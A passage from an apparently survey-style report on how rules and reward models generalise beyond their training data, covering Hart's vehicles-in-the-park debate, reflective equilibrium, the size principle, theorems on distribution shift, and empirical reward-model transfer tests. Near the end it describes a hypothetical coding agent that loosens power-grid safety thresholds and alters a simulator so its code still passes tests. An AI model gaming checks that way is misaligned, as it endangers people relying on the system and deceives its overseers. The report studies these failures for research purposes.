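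The generalists seem to be right, at least on the point that matters for learning. A learner can extend past judgments to new cases only if the judgments follow some pattern, whether or not anyone can state it. But the pattern may take a lot of data to find. If ten background conditions can each be present or absent, and any combination of them might reverse the force of a feature, there are 2^10, or 1,024, contexts to check for that feature alone. A neural network can easily represent such interactions, but it is harder to find data that include the contexts in which the feature's force is reversed.

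Critics also complain that people without principles are harder to predict, and so harder to rely on. Dancy answers that we can rely on people by and large to do what is right in the circumstances, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Ethics without Principles*. This fairly describes how we treat people we know, but it gives no reason to trust a new kind of learner in the same way before testing it.

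### Vehicles in the park

Courts have long experience of applying the fixed wording of legal rules to things the drafters never thought of. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of doubtful ones. He later called this feature open texture.

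Rules leave some cases unsettled, which Hart, quoted in Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), traced to two handicaps that affect anyone who tries to regulate the future: "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, so they haven't decided what they would want in all of them. Suppose lawmakers banned vehicles from a park to keep it quiet and never thought about a child's electric car. They didn't decide how much quiet to give up for the child's enjoyment, so studying the rule more closely won't settle that question.

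Hart did not think that this made rules uncertain in general. According to Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), he answered sceptics about legal rules that doubt about some applications doesn't imply doubt about most of them, and that most laws are clear enough for people to follow easily. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, disputed the idea that rules have a core of clear cases. In his example, local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but we can't tell whether the ban on vehicles excludes it without asking what the ban is for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Fuller as insisting that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself.

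The truck example doesn't fully support that claim, since the rule still clearly forbids a driver from taking a short cut across the park. It does show that a case can fit the words of a rule perfectly and fall outside its purpose. For learned rules, such cases may be more dangerous than borderline ones. An electric toy car at least looks like a borderline case, but nothing about the truck as a vehicle would alert a learner that had learned what "vehicle" means without learning the rule's purpose.

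In Caputo's simplified account, a judge deciding a new case looks to the statute and then to earlier decisions, tries to find the pattern in them, and extends it to the new facts. Sometimes several patterns fit the earlier decisions equally well. Caputo cites the English case of *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed. A mother was at home when a road accident injured her family. She heard about it some two hours later, went to the hospital, and suffered psychiatric injury from what she found there. Earlier claimants who had won damages had been at the scene or come to it soon afterwards. Those decisions fitted both "compensate people who witness the accident or its immediate aftermath at the scene" and "compensate anyone whose shock was foreseeable". Judges in this position choose by considerations such as justice, policy or principle. The House of Lords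 allowed the mother's claim.

Courts sometimes depart from the clear words of a statute. Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* describes a man who murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills contained no exception for such a case, but the court refused to enforce that part of the will because no one should profit from his own wrongdoing. Dworkin thought cases like this exposed a flaw in Hart's theory. He argued that the principle was already part of the law, so the judges were finding the law rather than making it.

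Caputo argues that jurisprudence and AI alignment share a structure. Precedents correspond to training data, a new case to a prompt, and a court's holding to the output. Caputo also pairs Dworkin's theory with Constitutional AI, which trains models with written principles, and pairs Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy with methods that give a model decided cases. The comparison works well for underdetermination, since several rules can fit the precedents just as several can fit the preference data.

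The comparison between courts and reward models works less well for new kinds of cases. A judge can recognise that a case is new, hear argument from both sides, and give reasons that later judges can examine. A higher court can reverse the decision. A reward model has no equivalent of these procedures. Courts' success with unforeseen cases depends heavily on these procedures, so that success is weak evidence that a model fitted to past verdicts would do as well without them.

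### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method that begins with considered judgments about cases, which are those a person makes with confidence, when calm and well informed and with nothing to gain. The person then looks for principles that would produce these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the person may revise either one, and continues until they fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium, and credited Goodman with having described the same mutual adjustment for rules of inference.

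When a principle conflicts with a judgement about a particular case, people may revise either one. Someone who believes in equal pay for equal work may notice that he has never minded a female colleague earning less, and decide that he was wrong not to mind. Someone who believes in maximising total happiness may realise that this could require punishing an innocent man to calm a mob, and decide to change the principle.

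Critics object that if the original judgments share a prejudice, reflective equilibrium may just make that prejudice more consistent. Rawls answered that people should also consider rival theories and the arguments for them, not just the principles that suit their existing judgments. That helps, but two careful people could still reach different conclusions, and Rawls left open whether everyone would converge.

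Preference-based training mostly derives a rule from judgments and does little to correct the judgments in light of the rule. A fitted reward model does disagree with some of the judgments it was fitted to, but this is because they fit badly with the rest, not because some principle explains where the rater went wrong. It can therefore treat a thoughtful minority view in the same way as a misclick. Developers make principled corrections by hand, for example by rewriting the instructions and collecting new comparisons when they notice that raters have been rewarding length. A rule that has been through several rounds of this deserves more trust than one fitted once, although the corrections cover only the sorts of case that somebody thought to examine.

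### How people infer the scope of a rule

People learn moral rules from few examples and rarely hear a full explanation of when they apply. Many moral rules forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it to happen. A child who learns not to break promises seldom concludes that she must also stop other people from breaking theirs. Some psychologists attribute such distinctions to emotional reactions, and others to an innate moral grammar. In *Rational Rules* (2021), Shaun Nichols argues that ordinary statistical learning can explain them.

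*Learning social rules* (2016) describes some of the experiments behind this view. Participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new examples. When every training example showed someone's action causing an outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions with other outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent the outcome.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, explain this by the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how people learn words. Suppose somebody shows you three Dalmatians and calls each a "fep". The word could mean "dog", but then it would be rather a coincidence that all three were Dalmatians. The examples are less surprising if the word has the narrower meaning, "Dalmatian".

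For a rule, the arithmetic goes as follows. Imagine a nursery rule about toys on the floor. The narrow version forbids four kinds of act, all of them ways of putting toys there. The wide version forbids eight, because it adds four ways of leaving them there. A child sees five violations, all among the four kinds that both versions forbid. If each violation is a random draw from the kinds the rule forbids, a given example has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow version and 1/8 under the wide one. For all five, the probabilities are

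(1/4)^5 = 1/1,024 and (1/8)^5 = 1/32,768

The ratio is 2^5, so the examples favour the narrow version by 32 to 1. A child who started out undecided should now be about 97% confident in it. A child who started out thinking the wide version was ten times as likely should favour the narrow one by only 3.2 to 1.

*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in earlier work needed only one sample violation to conclude that a rule covered acts and not omissions. The size principle can't fully explain this, because a single example would favour the narrower rule by just 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect new rules to cover only acts because most of the rules they learn do. To test this, they first taught some participants three rules that prohibited both causing an outcome and allowing it. Those participants were more likely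 than others to think that the next rule also prohibited allowing the outcome, so the expectation depends at least partly on experience.

Nichols's book covers two further beliefs that affect how people judge unfamiliar cases. One is that anything the rules don't expressly prohibit is permitted. The other is that some moral claims hold for everyone and others only for a particular group. People decide which kind a claim is partly by how widely others agree with it. Kant would answer that agreement, however wide, gives only comparative universality. The size principle helps a learner guess which rule a community has, but that rule may be a bad one.

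### Whether preference data support the same inference

The 32 to 1 ratio assumes that someone drew the examples independently and at random from the cases the rule covers. Suppose instead that an adult picks situations without regard to the rule and tells the child whether each one is a violation. If all five fall among the four kinds that both versions forbid, both versions predict the answer "violation" every time, so the ratio is 1 to 1. The calculation also assumes a way of counting kinds of act, but learners may group acts differently, as Goodman's riddle illustrates.

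Comparison data resemble the second situation, because nobody draws the pairs from the cases that the intended rule covers. The Bradley-Terry loss takes each pair as given, so it doesn't depend on how many prompts or responses a rule covers. This is mostly an advantage, because a learner that applied the size principle to InstructGPT's mostly English prompts would have had strong evidence that the rule was to follow instructions in English only.

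The written example answers from the first round of training are closer to the kind of sample the size principle assumes. Contractors wrote them to be good answers, so they are a sample of what the rule favours. The loss at this stage depends on the probability the model gives the written answer, and a model that spreads its probability over eight kinds of answer gives each one less than a model that keeps to four. Five examples from the four kinds would again favour the narrower model by 32 to 1. But contractors don't sample good answers at random. If they all write bulleted lists because lists are quick to write, training will favour lists as though they were part of what makes an answer good.

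Comparisons have a different advantage because they include the response the rater rejected. When two candidate rules predict opposite choices on a pair, the rater's choice is evidence for one rule over the other. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they are wrong 5% of the time. One choice then favours the rule that predicted it by 19 to 1, and two such choices favour it by 361 to 1. However, a developer has to think of the rival rule before deliberately collecting comparisons that separate the two.

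## What mathematics guarantees outside the training data

A developer who has fitted a reward model to comparisons usually has one measure of its performance, the error rate on held-back data. Several theorems relate that error rate, or the data behind it, to performance in other conditions. Their usefulness depends on their assumptions, which differ considerably.

### Three kinds of error

Call the training distribution P and the distribution of cases in use Q. Let L(z) be 1 if the rule gets case z wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The average error under P is

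err(P) = the sum, over all cases z, of P(z) × L(z)

and err(Q) is the same sum with Q in place of P. The worst-case error is the largest value of L(z) in any case to which the rule applies. It is 0 if the rule holds universally, and a single counterexample makes it 1.

Held-out data give an estimate of err(P), which can be very different from err(Q). For example, a reward model might be wrong about one response in 1,000 and score those flawed responses above all others. If it ranks everything else correctly, it will get about 99.8% of randomly drawn pairs right, because only about one pair in 500 contains a flawed response. But best-of-N picks a flawed response whenever one is among the N candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

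| N | Chance that best-of-N picks a flawed response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The reward model and err(P) are the same in every row. Only Q changes, because selecting from more candidates shifts the output towards whatever the reward model scores highest. The direction of the error also matters. If the one response in 1,000 were good but scored too low, the test result would be the same, but best-of-N would lose almost nothing.

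Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, and the KL penalty controls its size. Suppose the flawed responses score one point above the rest, which all score the same. The best penalised policy raises the share of flawed responses from 0.1% to about 0.3% when the penalty coefficient β is 1, and to about 96% when β is 0.1.

### How far an error rate carries over

There is a simple general bound on err(Q). For any case that can occur under P, Q(z) equals P(z) multiplied by the ratio Q(z)/P(z). Let M be the largest value of that ratio. Replacing every ratio in the sum with M can only make the sum larger, so

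err(Q) ≤ M × err(P)

The bound holds for any rule, however it was produced. Best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as likely as before, so in the example M is at most N. The bound is then 1% for N = 10 and 10% for N = 100, very close to the true figures. At N = 1,000 it is 100%, so it gives no information.

M is often far larger than this. If one training prompt in 10,000 is about tax and a product answers only tax questions, M is at least 10,000. With a training error of 0.1%, the bound is 1,000%, which rules nothing out. The reward model could get every tax question wrong and add only 0.01 percentage points to its test error, so the problem isn't just a weakness of the proof. If the training distribution contains no tax questions, M is infinite.

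For long responses, even a slight change in the policy can make M enormous, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time). If training makes each of 500 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 40 billion times as likely.

The bound also assumes the right answer to each case stays the same. New judges may change L, and then even M = 1 guarantees nothing. But a large M doesn't mean the rule will fail. A reward model that has learned the intended pattern may do equally well on tax questions, but err(P) and M aren't enough to establish this.

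One way to get a more useful bound is to assume that errors depend on a few features of a response. M then compares how often those features occur, rather than how often exact texts do. Most of the positive results below rely on such an assumption, but they also need comparisons that contain information about the features.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain possible for various kinds of data. They point out that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits would lead to the same outcome in the intended use.

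Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not affect best-of-N, which only compares responses to the same prompt. But it can change the result when a developer keeps the top-scoring tenth of answers to all prompts, or blocks every answer that scores below zero. The comparisons do not determine this constant. Numerical ratings do determine it, as *Poolwise* (2026) shows, because a reward model that predicts ratings is penalised for getting the level wrong.

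More flexible reward models can have more of this ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that gives each response both an average score and a spread. Doubling every average and spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The paper proves that adding two absolute judgments, such as whether a response passes a low bar and whether it passes a high one, is enough to determine both the averages and the spreads. The proof covers only the range of prompts and responses in the data.

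A feature that the data never vary causes a more serious problem. Suppose that

score = accuracy + w × flattery

and that the two responses in every recorded pair are equally flattering. The flattery term cancels from the difference between their scores, so the data fit equally well whether w is 0, 5 or −5. More comparisons of the same sort won't help. Once the policy produces responses that differ in flattery, though, w affects which one wins.

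Features that always vary together cause a similar problem. If the more accurate response is always the more detailed one, the comparisons determine only the combined weight of the two features. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) observes that a preference label doesn't identify the features that decided it. If most preferred answers are detailed or polite, the reward model may give those features more weight everywhere, even where they are irrelevant.

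Two items' scores are comparable only if the preference data link the items. For a fixed set of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) requires a chain of wins from every item to every other. If raters compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, their choices don't determine the difference between a poem's score and a recipe's.

Skalse and colleagues also consider raters who compare stretches of behaviour by agents that act over many steps. If raters compare every possible stretch infinitely often, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the data determine the reward for every step that can occur in the training environment. Raters who never made mistakes would provide less information, because a rater who always picks A over B reveals only that A is better, while one who picks A 73% of the time reveals that A's reward is one point higher.

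Preference comparisons don't constrain the rewards for steps that can't occur in training. If an agent trains in a sandbox with no way to send a real email, the comparisons contain no information about sending one. The reward the model assigns to sending one in deployment will depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias.

Methods that infer rewards by watching an expert act have weaker guarantees. For example, an action might lead to outcome X half the time and outcome Y otherwise. The expert's choices depend on the average reward, so rewards of 1 for X and 1 for Y explain them as well as rewards of 101 and −99. If the chance of X rises to 60% in deployment, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages 21. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds change, such a method could infer any average reward and still fit its training data perfectly. Their proof requires rewards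 that depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning algorithm can generalise beyond its training data from the data alone. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version in which each case has one of k possible labels and every way of labelling all the cases is equally probable. Any algorithm then has an expected error rate of (k − 1)/k on cases outside its training data, the same as random guessing.

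A preference has two possible labels, "A is better" and "B is better", so the expected error on unjudged comparisons is one half. In the earlier example, there are 2^20 ways to complete the record of 20 unjudged comparisons. For each comparison, half of these completions favour A and half favour B, regardless of what the raters chose elsewhere, so any prediction is right in exactly half of them.

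A guarantee about unseen cases therefore needs an assumption that connects them to the seen ones, much as Hume argued. Learning from preferences may still work. Giving every labelling equal weight amounts to assuming that people's unrecorded verdicts are as random as coin tosses, and they clearly aren't. For example, someone who prefers the clearer explanation of why the sky is blue will probably prefer the clearer explanation of the tides.

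*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this reply precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs given data. Nearly all possible strings of data have no pattern that would let a program shorten them much, and fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits. The theorem therefore averages over labellings that are almost all patternless, and a learner that prefers simple labellings can do well whenever the true labelling is simple.

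This is a good answer to the claim that the theorem proves no general learner can work. It is less useful to a developer than it seems, because the ideal learner in these proofs cannot be computed and a simple competing rule, such as "prefer the longer answer", may also fit the data.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

The positive results rely on specific assumptions about rewards and data rather than on a general preference for simplicity. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then only has to estimate the weights, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

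Zhu and colleagues prove that this estimate approaches the true weights as the number of comparisons, n, grows, but only when the error is measured along the differences between responses that appear in the data. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response can still do badly, as they show with an example that has four actions and, in effect, two features. The true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second.

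| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −0.9 | n − 1 with B |
| B | 1, 0 | −1.0 | n − 1 with A, one with C |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | one with B |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.1 | none |

D is the best action. C is better than B, but the data include only one comparison between them, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the rater will pick B about 27% of the time. When the rater picks B, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, and the policy chooses A or B, which loses about one point. Collecting more data doesn't help because all the additional comparisons are between A and B, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes.

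Their alternative is a pessimistic estimate, which scores each policy using the least favourable weights that are plausible given the data. The first feature's weight rests on a single comparison, so A and B receive a large deduction. Nobody compared D with anything, but it receives only a small deduction because its only feature is the one that distinguishes A from B. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of that feature's weight is about 0.02, against a true value of 0.1. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can beat that rate by more than a constant factor across problems with similar coverage.

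Coverage here depends on features, so a response that nobody has seen can be well covered. The guarantee therefore holds for new kinds of response, one of the four shifts distinguished at the start. It doesn't extend to the other three, because in the proof new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones and the standard of judgment stays the same.

The four-action example is contrived, and a developer who noticed the lone comparison between B and C could collect more. Zhu and colleagues suggest doing this systematically by asking raters about the pairs whose difference in features the data cover worst. The developer then needs only the list of features, which partly removes the need to think of a rival rule before testing for it. Zhu and colleagues also argue that the KL penalty is a rough form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data represent.

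The theorem is hard to apply to real reward models mainly because it assumes known, fixed features, whereas a neural network usually adjusts its features during training. For rewards that aren't weighted sums of fixed features, the bound contains an extra term that doesn't shrink as data accumulate, and Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove it. Pessimism also wouldn't help with the one-in-1,000 flaw if the flawed responses had ordinary-looking features, because the method would assign them little uncertainty.

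### When the true rewards are available

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that results like this treat the policy as an exact maximiser of an estimated reward and ignore how reinforcement learning finds it. They study the policy directly and ask how much worse a policy trained on n prompts performs on new prompts than the best policy does.

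The main assumption is feature coverage, which means that the features of any response to any prompt lie almost entirely within the space of features from the policy's training. The part outside that space must shrink at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of training prompts. A second assumption is that rewards are a weighted sum of features. Under these conditions, the gap provably shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many prompts. The constant in the bound doesn't grow directly with the number of features, which matters for language models because they have thousands.

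The proof relies on algorithmic stability, which means that replacing one training prompt with another barely changes the trained policy. The policy therefore can't depend much on the peculiarities of any single prompt, so its average reward in training is a fair estimate of its average reward on new prompts.

For policies trained step by step, the bound has another term that depends on the number of steps. To guarantee the n^(−1/2) rate, ordinary gradient ascent needs about n² steps, and the stochastic version, which takes less computation per step, needs about n⁴. With the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, n² is nearly a billion. Actual training may well reach that rate in fewer steps. Li and colleagues confirmed the predicted rates in simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions, far fewer than a language model has.

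The theorem assumes that the true rewards are available on the training prompts, so it does not address errors in a learned reward model, which have been this report's main concern so far. It therefore does not cover the flaw that affects one response in 1,000 or the disputed weight on flattery. It also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Li and colleagues have shown that, with correct scores and good coverage, the step from scores to behaviour need not add much error on average.

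They warn that anyone who applies the result in safety-critical settings without allowing for a misspecified reward could underestimate the errors. They also point out that a stable algorithm will reproduce any social biases in its training data.

### Training for a range of shifts

A developer who doesn't know how conditions will change can try to prepare for a set of possible changes at once. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train a reward model to minimise its worst-case loss over all distributions within a distance ρ of the training distribution. They mainly use total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

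If ρ is 0, this is ordinary training for average-case fit. If ρ is 1, the set contains every distribution, including one made up entirely of the rule's worst case, so only a universally valid rule could have zero error over the whole set. Values in between give a guarantee over a stated range of shifts, but it may be weak. When ρ is 0.2, a rule with a 0.1% error under P could have an error of up to 20.1%, because the shift could move a fifth of the probability onto cases that the rule gets wrong.

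The algorithm reweights the comparisons in each batch before the reward model takes a training step. In a batch of ten, each comparison would normally count for a tenth. With ρ at 0.2, the algorithm can take all the weight from the two easiest comparisons and give it to the hardest, which then counts for three tenths. Mandal and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets close to the best robust solution when rewards are weighted sums of features.

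The reward models started from a language model with two billion parameters and were trained on 400,000 comparisons. They were tested on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

| ρ | Average accuracy | Reasoning | Harder chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
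| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

The best setting improved the average by 0.6 points, which is within the noise between runs. The gain in reasoning is more convincing, though accuracy on harder chat questions fell. At ρ = 1 the reward model did about as well as guessing. This is probably partly because raters often get the hardest comparison in a batch wrong, so a reward model trained mainly on such comparisons learns from many mistakes.

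The best value of ρ also depends on the method and the test. When Mandal and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO, 0.8 worked best on one unfamiliar test set and 0.4 on another. A developer therefore needs some idea of how the data will shift to choose ρ well. The algorithm can only reweight the comparisons it has and can't add, for example, tax questions to data that contain none, so it prepares a reward model for a different mixture of familiar cases.

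### What would count as catastrophe

An error rate counts a clumsy sentence and a power cut as one mistake each. To distinguish them, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent's performance with two reference values. Baseline value is the value the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the value the designer can expect from a random course of events that is independent of their preferences and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest program can describe.

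For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

When η is 1, the agent has undone everything that made the baseline better than an arbitrary state of the world, and when η is 0.5, it has undone half of that. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world worse than the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the difference between the baseline and an arbitrary state.

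Marklund and colleagues rejected the best possible outcome as a reference for measuring performance, because an agent can fall well short of it and still be useful. They also rejected the worst possible outcome, because only a malicious agent would aim for it. People who clear a rainforest, for example, do great harm to the animals there without intending to, and would do more if they tried.

They calculate the values for a 48-by-48 grid where the designer wants to be near one cell and away from another. Baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from starting in a good position thanks to earlier human effort, and 3.7 from the improvements people would go on to make. Orthogonal value is 0. They then argue informally that the same drop would be a disaster in the building game Minecraft, where a random arrangement of a billion blocks would almost certainly not contain a city. A random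 arrangement would still be better than the worst case, which for a designer with a phobia might be a city of giant spiders.

The definition depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Somebody could design a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description, but this is a minor problem because no language in common use is like that.

A more important limitation is that V is an average. Suppose an agent in the grid achieves a value of 8 in 99% of deployments but loses everything in the remaining 1%, for a value of 0. Its average is 7.92, which is above the baseline, so its performance doesn't count as catastrophic for any η. A developer who cares about rare disasters would have to apply the definition to individual deployments, or to the worst few per cent of them.

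### When a capable agent pursues a fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proves a theorem about how such outcomes could arise. It considers an agent that maximises a proxy reward, such as a reward model fitted to human choices. The theorem gives a minimum amount of information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must contain to keep the agent's expected performance above a safety threshold.

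The theorem has several conditions. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and the proxy scores outcomes without regard to the actions that led to them. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, and they are also independent of what the agent is able to bring about. Under these conditions,

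bits of information needed ≥ D / a

Here a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, which is the chance that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over possible environments. D is a KL divergence that grows as the safety threshold rises above the value of optimising an arbitrary objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and that value, after a small allowance for its variability, is 0.001, D is about 4 bits.

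The formula for the minimum information divides by *a*, the probability that the most attainable outcome is achievable, because identifying one safe outcome isn't enough. That outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy must identify others to fall back on. If *a* is one in a billion, the minimum is about 4 billion bits. A choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

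In one example, a coding agent manages the software for an energy grid, and its proxy objective rewards fewer outages and more simulation tests passed. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The designer could forbid both actions after discovering them, but there are too many other possibilities to list. An agent acting at random in the same position would probably do little damage, because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

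### Whether the conditions are realistic

The least realistic condition is that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other, however similar. In practice, people who dislike a blackout on Monday will also dislike one on Tuesday. The condition is close to the no-free-lunch theorem's assumption that every labelling is equally likely, and it rules out the generalisation that preference-based training depends on.

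Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which the agent generalises perfectly within known groups of outcomes but not at all between groups. The bound has the same form, except that *a* is now the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that the bound would still be very large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments and grouping them therefore wouldn't raise *a* by much.

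That argument works for narrow groups but not for broad ones. "The agent leaves the grid alone" is a group of outcomes that an agent could bring about in almost any environment. If the designer's preferences treated all of those outcomes alike, a would be close to 1, and the minimum in the numerical example would fall from 4 billion bits to about 4. The agent could still be unsafe, since the theorem gives only a minimum, but the alarming figures depend on how broadly human preferences generalise, which the theorem takes as given.

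A language model also starts with far more information than its preference data contain, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and fear. Four billion bits is only half a gigabyte, a small fraction of that writing. But having this information does not guarantee that it ends up in the objective the model pursues.

The other conditions are idealisations that fit some systems better than others. No actual agent knows its environment exactly or finds the perfect policy, although more capable agents come closer. Developers can also update an objective as they observe the agent, and Marklund and colleagues recommend studying when this would avert catastrophe. They also note that most deployed systems have fixed parameters and don't explicitly maximise anything while in use. Some researchers worry that such systems could behave as if they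 were maximising something, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they would.

Their paper also proves a more hopeful result about an agent that maximises λ × proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. This penalty has the same form as the one in preference-based training, with λ corresponding to 1/β. Provided that some of the best such uninformed policies turn out better than others, any positive amount of information is enough for some proxy and some value of λ to improve on the uninformed starting point. A weak objective can therefore be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. The proof shows that a suitable λ exists but gives no way to calculate it for a real model, so developers have to look for it by experiment.

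## Tests of reward models on unfamiliar prompts, responses and people

In the simplest experiments on generalisation, which involve no policy, a researcher trains a reward model on one set of human judgments, uses it to score pairs of responses from another set, and counts how often the response that people preferred gets the higher score. Random guessing would get 50% right.

A perfect score is unrealistic because preference data contain mistakes and disagreements. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model on 160,800 comparisons from its own training data, and it still ranked 26% of the pairs incorrectly. They also had GPT-4 label the pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on these data, but on only 34% of those it ranked incorrectly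 both times. Some of the apparent errors are probably bad labels, although GPT-4 and the reward model may also share a bias. An accuracy of 75% can therefore be close to the best available, so a reward model's score on unfamiliar data is best compared with the score of one trained on the same kind of data as the test.

### Early results

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model for English summaries by machine-translating its test data into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell from 72.3% in English to 70.3% when they translated only the prompts and to 65.7% when they translated only the responses. The larger drop for responses is a concern for preference-based training because that training mainly changes the responses.

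They also replaced, inserted or deleted random words to vary the size of the shift. When they altered a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than the reward model's confidence (the probability it gave to its own choice). The gap closed only when the text was badly scrambled, so the reward model was most overconfident about slightly unfamiliar responses. Scrambled words aren't a realistic shift, and this was one small model, but the pattern suggests that developers shouldn't rely on confidence as a warning.

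Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared separate reward models with the implicit reward of a policy trained by DPO. The two did about equally well on familiar data, where the separate reward model did better in 52% of comparisons, but it did better in more than 90% of comparisons on unfamiliar data. Across five kinds of distribution shift, DPO's implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

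### Moving between datasets with the same aim

Le and colleagues ask whether a reward model trained to recognise helpfulness in one dataset recognises it in another. Their helpfulness datasets are Anthropic Helpful, which records which of two responses a person preferred; HelpSteer3, which has graded preferences from several annotators; and UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. These are the accuracies of a Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained on each dataset's original labels:

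| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Comparing figures within a row is misleading because some datasets are harder than others. The model trained on HelpSteer3 drops 18 points when tested on Anthropic Helpful, but even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful scores only 72.6% there. The loss from training on a different dataset is the difference within the column, about 12 points. All the models beat guessing by a clear margin on datasets they weren't trained on, so they have learned something that the datasets share.

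Among the harmlessness datasets, a Llama model trained on RAIL scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, higher than the 89.3% scored by a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. In the other direction, a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 81.2% on RAIL, against 91.1% for one trained on RAIL. How well a model transfers between two datasets can evidently depend on which one it was trained on. Averaged over both categories and two families of models, training on a different dataset lowered scores by 5.2 points.

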